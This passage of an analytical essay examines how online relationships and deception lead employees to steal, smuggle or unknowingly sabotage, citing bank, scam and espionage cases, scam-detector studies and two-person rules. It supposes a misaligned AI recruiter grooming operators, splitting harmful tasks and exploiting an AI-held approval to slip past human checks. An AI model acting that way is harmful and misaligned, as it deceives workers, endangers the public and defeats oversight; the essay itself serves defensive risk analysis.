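The following week a worried employee told Mitchell about the wires, and he alerted a director. Hanes then asked the board to borrow another $18 million. When the last director to vote said he was not comfortable betting the farm, Hanes replied, "I've already bet your farm for you." The board unanimously refused. The chief financial officer contacted the Federal Reserve on 21 July, and regulators closed the bank a week later.

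Hanes pleaded guilty to embezzlement and received 293 months in prison. According to the FDIC OIG's *Former CEO of failed bank sentenced to prison*, the bank's investors lost $9 million, but a judge later awarded them about $8.1 million that the FBI had recovered.

### Why he did not stop

Hanes told the court he had believed in the deal until January 2024, six months after the bank closed. He had flown to Perth to find his partners, and he was in touch with them until he landed. His trip is good evidence that the belief was real. But he had lied to his staff about a client and to Mitchell about whose money it was, so he must have known he was not supposed to use it.

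Economists who study failing banks have a name for a similar situation: gambling for resurrection. A banker who is already ruined has little to lose from one more risky bet. Let R be what escaping ruin is worth to him, D the extra punishment he will suffer if he takes more money and loses it, and p his probability that the next payment will release the rest. Paying looks worthwhile to him when

pR > (1 − p)D,

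which means when p is above D / (R + D). By 5 July Hanes had already sent about $35 million, and the maximum sentence for his offence was 30 years however much he took. If D was a tenth of R, he needed only a 9 per cent chance that the platform was honest. The earlier example of a victim spending his own savings needed one third.

After winning Hanes's trust, the scammers got him to commit a small theft, then made a larger one look like the only way to undo it. A recruiter who wanted a power cut could also get a worker to break minor rules. But it would be much harder to present sabotage as the remedy, because damaging a transformer wouldn't undo those violations. At most the recruiter could promise to keep quiet about them in return, and the worker would then be acting out of fear.

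Hanes also never set out to harm the bank. He expected to put the money back with a profit. In the published accounts, Bella and her colleagues keep demanding more money but do not tell him to take it from Heartland, and they may not have cared where it came from. This is worrying because nobody had to propose a crime to him, so he never heard the kind of offer that the Tesla employee reported to his security office. But the method works only when the worker can think of a way to get what the recruiter wants, and few people will think of opening a particular breaker by themselves.

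### A bookkeeper and a divorcée

Lower-ranking employees can't order people to break rules as a bank's chief executive can, but some have also stolen for someone they met online. Sharon Schmalzriedt, who kept the books at the Lewiston, Minnesota, office of National Chemicals, had begun an online relationship with a man she knew as Erik Lockwood, who told her he needed money. In 2024 she admitted diverting the company's money, and according to the criminal complaint she had been doing so for years (The Star's *A business in the US lost millions in a scam* (2024)). The company had noticed irregularities and fired her for gross negligence in March 2023, so it may at first have taken the theft for incompetence.

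A woman in a southeast Minnesota romance scam case bankrupted her employer and must repay more than $3.7 million, according to a local radio report reposted in NASGA's *$3.7 Million in Restitution Ordered in SE MN ‘Romance Scam’ Case* (2024). In Kentucky, a divorced woman named Bridget Johnson embezzled $4 million, gave it all to a romance scammer and received 15 years in prison, according to Shugerman's *She Embezzled $4 Million—and Gave It All to a Romance Scammer* (2019).

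Schmalzriedt is perhaps a closer match than Hanes for the workers a recruiter would want. She had a modest job with access to something valuable, and she kept stealing for years, as a well-managed spy does. Her case suggests that an online attachment can last through years of wrongdoing at work.

These cases don't show how often scam victims steal from their employers. Theft on this scale leaves money missing from the accounts, so the thieves tend to be found, but court records leave out victims who considered taking company money and didn't. Scams have so many victims that many of them must handle other people's money at work, so even if only a tiny share steal, they could produce regular news stories.

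### Mules and couriers

Scam victims also commit crimes outside work. Some become money mules, who move stolen money for criminals, knowingly or not. The request usually sounds like a favour. An online partner says he is abroad or his account is frozen, and asks the victim to receive a payment and send it on. The victim loses no money and may even keep a little. American authorities often start by sending mules a warning letter, partly because many do not understand what they are doing, and those who carry on after that will find it hard to claim ignorance.

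In drug smuggling cases, courts have to decide what the courier believed. Paul Frampton, a physicist at the University of North Carolina, thought he had been courting a bikini model online. In January 2012 he flew to Bolivia to meet her, but she never appeared, and he agreed to take a suitcase he believed was hers. Police in Buenos Aires found nearly two kilograms of cocaine in it. A friend had warned him there might be drugs in the lining. Prosecutors produced messages in which he seemed to know about the drugs. He said the messages were jokes. The court sentenced him to four years and eight months.

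In December 2014, customs officers in Kuala Lumpur found more than a kilogram of methamphetamine in a bag that Maria Exposto was carrying. Exposto, an Australian grandmother, had gone to Shanghai to meet an American soldier she knew only online, and she said she was carrying the bag for a stranger. One court believed her, but a higher court sentenced her to death in 2018. Malaysia's highest court acquitted her the following year.

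Frampton and Hanes each heard the truth from a friend and went ahead anyway. These are only two cases, and court cases leave out people who heeded such a warning. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a single warning will break an attachment that has lasted for months.

### People who did not know about the bomb

Deception can also lead people to commit violence they would presumably refuse to commit knowingly. In April 2023 Darya Trepova handed a statuette to Vladlen Tatarsky, a Russian pro-war blogger, in a St Petersburg café. It exploded and killed him. She said she had opposed the war and that her contacts had told her the statuette held a listening device. A Russian court sentenced her to 27 years in prison.

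Russian recruiters have used similar deceptions in Ukraine. A 19-year-old told the Guardian in 2025 that someone had hired him on Telegram to spray-paint a police station in Rivne. He looked in the bag he had collected, saw a bomb and called the police. Other recruits knew more about the job but were still deceived. In March 2025 an explosion in Ivano-Frankivsk killed a 17-year-old boy and maimed a 15-year-old. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said the boys had assembled explosive devices for a Russian handler, who set one off remotely while they were carrying it. The SBU has an interest in frightening off other recruits, but the death and injury are not in doubt.

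The SBU has used unwitting people too. A lorry bomb damaged the bridge between Russia and Crimea in October 2022 and killed the driver. Vasyl Maliuk, the head of the SBU, later acknowledged the operation and said the people who moved the cargo had not known what it was.

The lorry driver did terrible damage simply by doing his job. The planners didn't have to befriend him or change his mind about anything, because carrying a sealed load was a normal part of his work. His case counts against the need for cultivation as much as for it, since a recruiter doesn't need a relationship when an ordinary task can be made to do the harm.

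### Does one small step lead to a large one?

Case officers ask for a telephone directory before they ask for secrets, and Iran's handlers began by asking for graffiti. Psychologists call starting with a small request the foot-in-the-door technique. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked householders in California to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in front of their homes. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17 per cent agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those who had accepted a tiny sign on the same subject two weeks earlier. The usual explanation is that people who have done a small favour begin to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things.

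Later experiments found a much smaller effect. In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined the results of 120 experimental groups and concluded that the effect is real but small. Nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite effect. The technique also worked best when the second request resembled the first. That is a problem for a recruiter, because few harmless favours resemble sabotage.

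At the rates assumed earlier, a recruiter with only 50 operators to approach would almost certainly fail, even if a string of favours doubled the share willing to damage their equipment. Small requests probably matter more for finding out who is willing than for making people willing. Someone who refuses to send a photograph of the canteen will not do anything worse, so the recruiter can drop him.

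Hanes's escalation fits the theory badly. He went from a $5,000 wire to $1.5 million in two weeks because of what he stood to lose.

### The missing saboteur

Hanes, Schmalzriedt and Johnson moved money, and Frampton carried a suitcase. None of them damaged the equipment they looked after, and neither did the Israeli soldiers and technicians who passed information to Iran. Shutting down a water plant for an online companion would be very different from any of these acts, and from installing an app for an AI friend, as volunteers did in the week-long texting experiment.

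People do sabotage their own workplaces, though, and intelligence services have apparently got them to do it. In April 2021 an explosion damaged Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment site. That December, the Jewish Chronicle reported that the Mossad had recruited up to ten Iranian scientists to destroy a centrifuge hall there, and that the scientists believed they were working for dissident groups. Israel has not officially confirmed the story. If it is accurate, the Mossad recruited under a false flag, appealed to a cause the scientists already supported, and was able to get explosives to them.

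The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported in 2024 that Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer, had carried equipment infected with the Stuxnet sabotage software into the same site in 2007. Dutch intelligence had recruited him, but it is unclear whether he knew what he was installing.

These reports are evidence that trusted people sometimes sabotage the things they work on. They are weaker evidence that remote cultivation could lead to this, because a state had prepared each operation around one target and could offer far more than conversation. They also suggest two different routes to sabotage. The scientists reportedly knew they were committing sabotage and thought it was right, while van Sabben may not have known.

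### Why trust might stop short of sabotage

One explanation is that hardly anyone has tried. Scam syndicates want people's savings, and Iran's handlers seem rarely to have asked for sabotage at work. This probably explains a good deal, and it is also the easiest thing for AI to change, because a misaligned AI or a hostile state using AI might want the sabotage itself.

A second possibility is that the personal stakes are too high. Hanes's case makes this doubtful, because he had a family, a good name and a comfortable living, and still risked 30 years in prison. Schmalzriedt risked prison for years. High stakes deter people who expect to get caught or to fail, and Hanes and Schmalzriedt both seem to have expected, at least for a while, that the money would come back. An operator who damaged his plant and caused a blackout could not hope to undo it before anyone noticed.

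Knowing who the victims would be may also deter people. A person who takes money from a company can tell himself that nobody is hurt, whereas an operator knows that the line supplies hospitals. But Hanes's victims, the bank's 30 or so shareholders, were his friends and neighbours, and some of them lost most of their retirement savings. Seeing them every day did not stop him, because he did not think they would be harmed. An operator would need some similar reason to believe that nobody would get hurt.

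The effect of professional identity is harder to judge. Operators train for years to keep a system running, and wrecking it would go against that training. Bankers presumably feel the same about losing depositors' money, but that did not stop Hanes, who lectured others on sound banking. His chief financial officer had the specific duty of reporting suspicious transfers and still approved eight of them. Resentment can also turn a skilled worker against the system he knows. In 2000 Vitek Boden, who had worked for the contractor that installed the sewage controls in an Australian shire, used radio equipment to spill about 800,000 litres of sewage after the council refused him a job. He did this without being recruited by anyone. An AI that listened to thousands of workers could look for resentful ones, but it would have a harder time creating resentment in someone who liked his job.

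The best explanation is probably the lack of a plausible innocent story. In the stories they were told, Hanes was making an investment, Exposto was carrying a stranger's bag, and Trepova was delivering a microphone. Their actions would have been far less harmful if those stories had been true. An operator already knows what happens when he opens a valve, so a friend's reason for opening it would have to be convincing enough to override his training.

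This can be written as a sum. Let b be the share of workers who would believe an innocent explanation for an act, i the share of those believers who would then do it, and k the share of the rest who would do it knowing that it was harmful. The share who do it is

bi + (1 − b)k.

In an invented example with 50 operators, half of those who believe the recruiter's story go ahead with the harmful act, and k is 1 in 20,000. If 1 in 1,000 operators believes the story, the chance that at least one carries out the act is about 2.7 per cent. If 1 in 50 believes it, the chance is about 40 per cent. The example shows that a better story can help a recruiter far more than a warmer friendship. Friendship helps mostly by making the story easier to believe.

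The size of b depends heavily on the act. It must be close to zero for shutting off a city's water, but it could be much higher for letting in a contractor, opening a file or putting off an inspection, which workers do for good reasons every week. The Ukrainian electricity workers who opened infected attachments in 2015 believed an innocent story in a single email from a stranger. Deliberate sabotage by a worker therefore looks rare and difficult to bring about, but a worker could quite easily help an attacker without knowing it.

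An AI could tell more convincing stories than human scammers do. A scam worker with a script can't discuss maintenance schedules with an engineer, but a language model can discuss the equipment in the engineer's terms and remember what he said about it last month. It could also divide a task among several people who each see only a harmless part, as the planners of the Crimean bridge attack did with their cargo. But it can't make a dangerous act safe, and an experienced operator may know his plant better than any model that has never seen it.

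An operator's knowledge would protect him only as long as he was willing to use it. Hanes had enough training to see through the Hong Kong account, and a friend told him outright that it was a scam. He still sent another $12.4 million, because by then he stood to lose everything if he doubted the story. To make an operator that stubborn, a recruiter would have to give him something he could lose by doubting. Most people would probably value an online friendship less than a $40 million balance on a phone screen, even if the money did not exist.

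## Would the approach be noticed, and would a second person stop it?

A recruiter can fail even if the worker likes him and half believes his story. The messaging service might close his account, the worker or a colleague might tell the security office, or a second operator might refuse to help with the act itself. The messaging service has the earliest chance to notice, because it carries the messages from the first day.

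### Filters that read one message at a time

Gressel and colleagues tested three moderation tools that AI companies offer to software developers. They could not ethically send victims' real chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues based on a scammers' playbook. Each dialogue covered seven days of the Hook and Line stages. Experts on the scam checked a random 40 per cent of the dialogues for realism. The researchers ran every message through each tool and counted a dialogue as flagged if the tool flagged at least one message. They did the same with three other kinds of dialogue, using 250 of each.

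| Dialogues flagged | Meta's Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's Moderation API | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance-baiting | 2.0 per cent | 18.8 per cent | 1.6 per cent |
| Tax scams | 97.6 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| Overpayment scams | 75.6 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4 per cent | 0.4 per cent | 0 |

Whenever the tools flagged romance baiting, they did so for the wrong reason. OpenAI's tool, for example, flagged an affectionate joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. Llama Guard did well at detecting tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands. The other two tools mainly look for abusive language and caught no scams of any kind.

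This is good evidence that checking messages one by one won't expose a recruiter. It doesn't show much about whether messaging services would notice one, because they can also look at how an account behaves, such as how many strangers it contacts.

### Detectors that follow the whole conversation

Other researchers have since built detectors that remember earlier messages. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes one that keeps a running summary of the chat, including who the stranger claims to be. It updates the summary every five messages when nothing seems wrong, and every two once the threat looks high.

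One scam detector flagged all 83 real conversations with romance fraudsters in a test, typically by the sixth message, although the median conversation ran to 469. On a second set of shorter conversations, covering eight kinds of scam, it caught 126 of 128 scams and wrongly flagged 4 of 150 harmless chats.

These results are much better than the moderation tools', but the harmless chats were an easy test. Most came from public collections of dialogue, none of which consists of strangers becoming friends online. An alert by the sixth message suggests that the detector recognises the typical opening of a romance scam, perhaps from an unlikely persona such as a celebrity or an army officer. A recruiter posing as an engineer from a neighbouring utility would look more like a real acquaintance.

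Even at the measured false alarm rate of 2.7 per cent, most alarms would be false if recruiters are rare. If 1 in 1,000 new online acquaintances of a utility's staff were a recruiter (an invented figure), a detector that caught every recruiter would raise about 27 false alarms for each real one.

It is harder to tell when the request is coming. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PreScam*, reconstructed 11,573 scam conversations from reports filed with the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. They asked models to judge, at each point, whether the scammer was about to ask for money or information. Four general-purpose language models did worse than a simple baseline that used only the number of rounds so far. A smaller model trained on such conversations did better than the baseline and the four general-purpose models.

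With each method set to give false alarms 10 per cent of the time, the warnings came only about one to two turns before the request. But these conversations were short, so one or two turns could be a good part of the conversation. In a friendship that had lasted months, the number of rounds would presumably be a much poorer clue that a request was coming.

Some models also give more useful warnings than others. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that advised renters during scripted online conversations about housing, 240 of which were scams. The share of scams in which a model told the renter to check something, be careful or stop ranged from 0 to 96.3 per cent across the models. Some models stepped in but misidentified the problem. The stronger commercial models had particular trouble when the person or company might be real but had no control over the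 property. A recruiter who borrowed the name of a genuine supplier would pose a similar problem.

All of these detectors need access to the messages, and recruiters usually move the conversation to an encrypted app early on. A detector would then have to run on the worker's own phone or inside the app. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) describes a prototype for the messaging app LINE that sorts messages into the stages of a romance scam and gives advice for each. But employers can hardly insist on reading their staff's private chats, and a worker who is enjoying a friendship has little reason to turn on a program that might flag it as a scam.

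### Why targets stay quiet

People often recognise a fake profile without realising what it is for. In a survey of LinkedIn and Facebook users reported by the University of Portsmouth, three-quarters said they had knowingly received requests from suspicious profiles, but 53 per cent could not name a state that uses such profiles. Users were more likely to suspect trolling or fraud than economic espionage. A technician who thinks a profile belongs to a troll will probably delete the request and tell nobody at work.

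Surveys of scam victims give very different reporting rates. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) found that 79 per cent of victims had told at least one organisation, most often a bank, but only 13 per cent had told the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement. *Romance Scams Put Millions of Adults 50-plus at Risk* (2026), by AARP, an American organisation for older people, found that 55 per cent of those who lost money had not reported it anywhere. In a survey by the security company Malwarebytes, 40 per cent of romance-scam victims had never told anyone.

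The kind of scam probably explains the difference. Gallup counted every kind, including fake online shops, and the median loss was $500. Someone whose parcel never arrives calls the bank to get his money back. A romance-scam victim also has to admit that he believed in the relationship, and AARP found that shame was the main reason for silence. According to PYMNTS's *Scam Victims Stay Silent but Banks Pay the Price*, more than a quarter of victims who did not tell their bank did not know that they could.

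In AARP's survey, 90 per cent of adults said they would report a loss, but only 45 per cent of victims had done so. An employer who asks staff whether they would report a suspicious friend should therefore expect many more to say yes than would actually do it.

A worker who is being cultivated has even less reason to report it, because he has lost no money and may fear for his job. The Five Eyes bulletin published by the Government of Canada asks people to contact their security office if a recruiter targets them. It also warns that people who passed on information have faced prosecution, dismissal and loss of their security clearance. A consultant who has written two harmless reports for a suspicious client may not know whether the office will treat him as a target or a suspect.

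A simple model describes his choice. Let L be what he expects to lose by reporting, H what he expects to lose if his employer finds out later, and d the chance he gives to being found out. If he thinks only of himself, he reports when

L < dH.

If a worker puts the chance of discovery at 1 in 10, staying silent looks better to him unless discovery would be more than ten times as bad as reporting. A harsher punishment doesn't give him more reason to report if he expects to suffer it either way, because it makes both outcomes worse.

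American security rules are meant to get people to report early. Since 2017, clearance holders have had to report continuing close ties with people they know to be foreign nationals. The rule doesn't cover an online friend who claims to come from Ohio. When it does apply, a worker who has kept quiet for months has already broken it, so reporting the relationship would also mean admitting the violation.

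### What warning campaigns achieved

In April 2021 CPNI, the British body that advised on protecting national infrastructure, launched a campaign called Think Before You Link. (Its successor, NPSA, is part of MI5.) Research for the campaign found strong parallels between hostile states' approaches and online romance and financial scams, according to City Security Magazine's *Think before you link*.

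CPNI's *Think Before You Link* (2021) reports that the campaign reached more than 450,000 civil servants and that visits to its website rose by 3,630 per cent in a month. These figures show that people paid attention, but not whether anybody refused a request or reported a profile as a result. NPSA's *Think before you link*, a pack for employers, suggests reviewing reporting statistics and running surveys or focus groups afterwards, but there seems to be no published evaluation based on such results. A rise in reports would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that staff were more alert or that recruiters were more active.

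Israel began its campaign against spying for Iran, "Easy money, heavy price", in July 2025. Cyprus Mail's *National advertising blitz urges Israelis not to spy for Iran* (2025) describes a video in which the campaign shows a father eating with his family and then asks, in a caption, whether 5,000 shekels (about $1,490) is worth ruining his life. The campaign also publicised prison terms of up to 15 years, according to The Jerusalem Post.

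The published figures aren't enough to tell whether the campaign worked. The Shin Bet counted more than 25 recruitment cases and over 35 indictments in the year before the launch, and The Jerusalem Post gives similar totals for calendar year 2025. The two periods overlap by half a year, and recruitment attempts were rising steeply at the time. There was also no comparison group, because the whole country saw the adverts.

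The Israeli adverts address people who know the job is wrong and are tempted by the money. A worker who thinks he is helping a friend would probably not recognise himself in them. The threat of prison may also make a recruit who has hung a few posters and regrets it less willing to come forward.

### What employers can do

An employer can lower that expected loss by promising not to punish staff who report a suspicious relationship, even if they have already been careless. The best evidence that such promises work comes from aviation. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, and it has received more than a million reports. If someone reports an unintentional breach within ten days, the regulator generally waives the penalty, though not for crimes.

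So skilled workers will report their own mistakes in large numbers when they are protected. But a pilot who reports straying from his altitude is admitting a slip, which is much less embarrassing than admitting a secret romance. There seem to be no published figures on whether similar promises of protection make people report recruiters.

The promise also has limits, because no employer can excuse somebody who has already sold customers' data, and a worker still attached to his friend may not want to report at all. Personnel reliability programmes can take people off sensitive duty without blaming them, but a worker who loses pay or standing will still feel punished. A temporary move on full pay would harm him less. Staff also need somebody to tell who doesn't answer to their manager, since the worried employee at Heartland Tri-State Bank took concerns about the chief executive to a client.

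Employers can also help staff who are being scammed or blackmailed by offering confidential advice or a loan. Gallup found that scams had harmed the mental health of nearly three-quarters of people in affected households and caused at least moderate financial hardship for 46 per cent. A worker in that position may have a debt and a secret, and the employer's help makes both less useful to a recruiter.

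Blackmail may be the easiest case. An employer can announce in advance that it will not fire anyone over intimate pictures, which removes the threat of exposure at work but not the threat of exposure to a spouse. These ideas are inferred from how scams and blackmail work, and no published trial seems to have tested whether such help prevents insider harm. Shan Hanes kept wiring the bank's money after a friend told him plainly that he was in a scam.

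Employers can also require staff to check unusual requests through a channel that the person asking did not supply. A woman told Gallup that her father was issuing his firm's payroll when an email, apparently from an employee, asked him to change the account for that employee's pay. He was busy and did it immediately. A call to the employee would have exposed the fraud. Another woman paid callers posing as a sheriff's department and a vet more than $780 for surgery on her lost cat. Her husband then called the city police, who told him it was a scam.

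Cases in which a call exposed an impostor are good evidence that calling can work, but weaker evidence that busy people will do it. Calling also does little against an online friend who asks a favour in his own name, because he isn't pretending to be anyone the company knows. A rule about what may be done works better than a rule about who may ask. For example, if operators may change a safety setting only on a written work order, the friend's request isn't enough, however convincing he is.

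### One per cent of one per cent

Some acts are dangerous enough that employers apply the two-person rule. Suppose a recruiter has a 1 per cent chance of turning any given operator. If the two operators' decisions are independent, the chance that he turns both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 0.01 per cent. The rule has made him a hundred times less likely to succeed.

The calculation assumes that the two people act independently. More generally, if the first person gives way with probability p and the second then goes along with probability c, the chance that both act is pc. The table keeps p at 1 per cent and uses invented values of c for the middle rows.

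| Relationship between the two | c | Both act |
|---|---|---|
| They decide independently | 1 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| One recruiter works on both | 10 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| The first often manages to mislead the second | 50 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| The second approves whatever the first asks | 100 per cent | 1 per cent |

An AI system could easily try to win over both operators under different names. It could use what one tells it about the other, and a story that convinced the first might well convince a colleague with the same training. The two may also share a reason for resentment, such as the planned closure of their plant. But misleading the second person is probably the bigger danger, because the recruiter then needs to win over only one. Hanes's staff followed the rule on his wire transfers, and the money still left the bank.

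Habit can have the same effect without any deceit. In August 2007, crews at a US Air Force base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people in turn had skipped or only partly done the checks that should have caught the mistake, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours. These checks were done one after another, not by two people acting together, but they show how little a second person adds when everyone assumes that someone else has looked.

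A recruiter may also have several operators to choose from. If a site has 12 operators and the recruiter has a 1 per cent chance of turning each one, the chance of turning at least one is about 11 per cent, and the chance of turning at least two is about 0.6 per cent. Requiring two people therefore makes success about 18 times less likely, compared with 100 times if the recruiter had only one pair to target. The two recruits would also need to work the same shift. If one recruit could mislead his partner half the time, the recruiter's chance would rise to about 6 per cent.

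If a two-person rule forces a recruiter to approach both workers, it also doubles the number of people who might report him. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report is 19 per cent. The rule also makes a worker who believes an innocent story repeat it to a colleague who has never met the friend who told it. A reason for opening a valve that seemed sensible after months of messages may sound absurd when he says it aloud in the control room.

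Requiring two approvals works against a misaligned AI only if both approvers are human. If a company lets an AI system give one of the approvals and that system is the recruiter, the system needs to turn only one person, and the figure in the example goes back to 1 per cent.

Two-person rules cover only the acts that someone thought to list. They don't stop a worker from photographing a control panel or describing the shift rota to a friend, and they rarely cover failures to act, such as ignoring an alarm. They also cost money, because two qualified people must be present. A small waterworks with one operator on the night shift has no second person to ask, and a friend who has chatted with that operator for months will know which nights he works alone.
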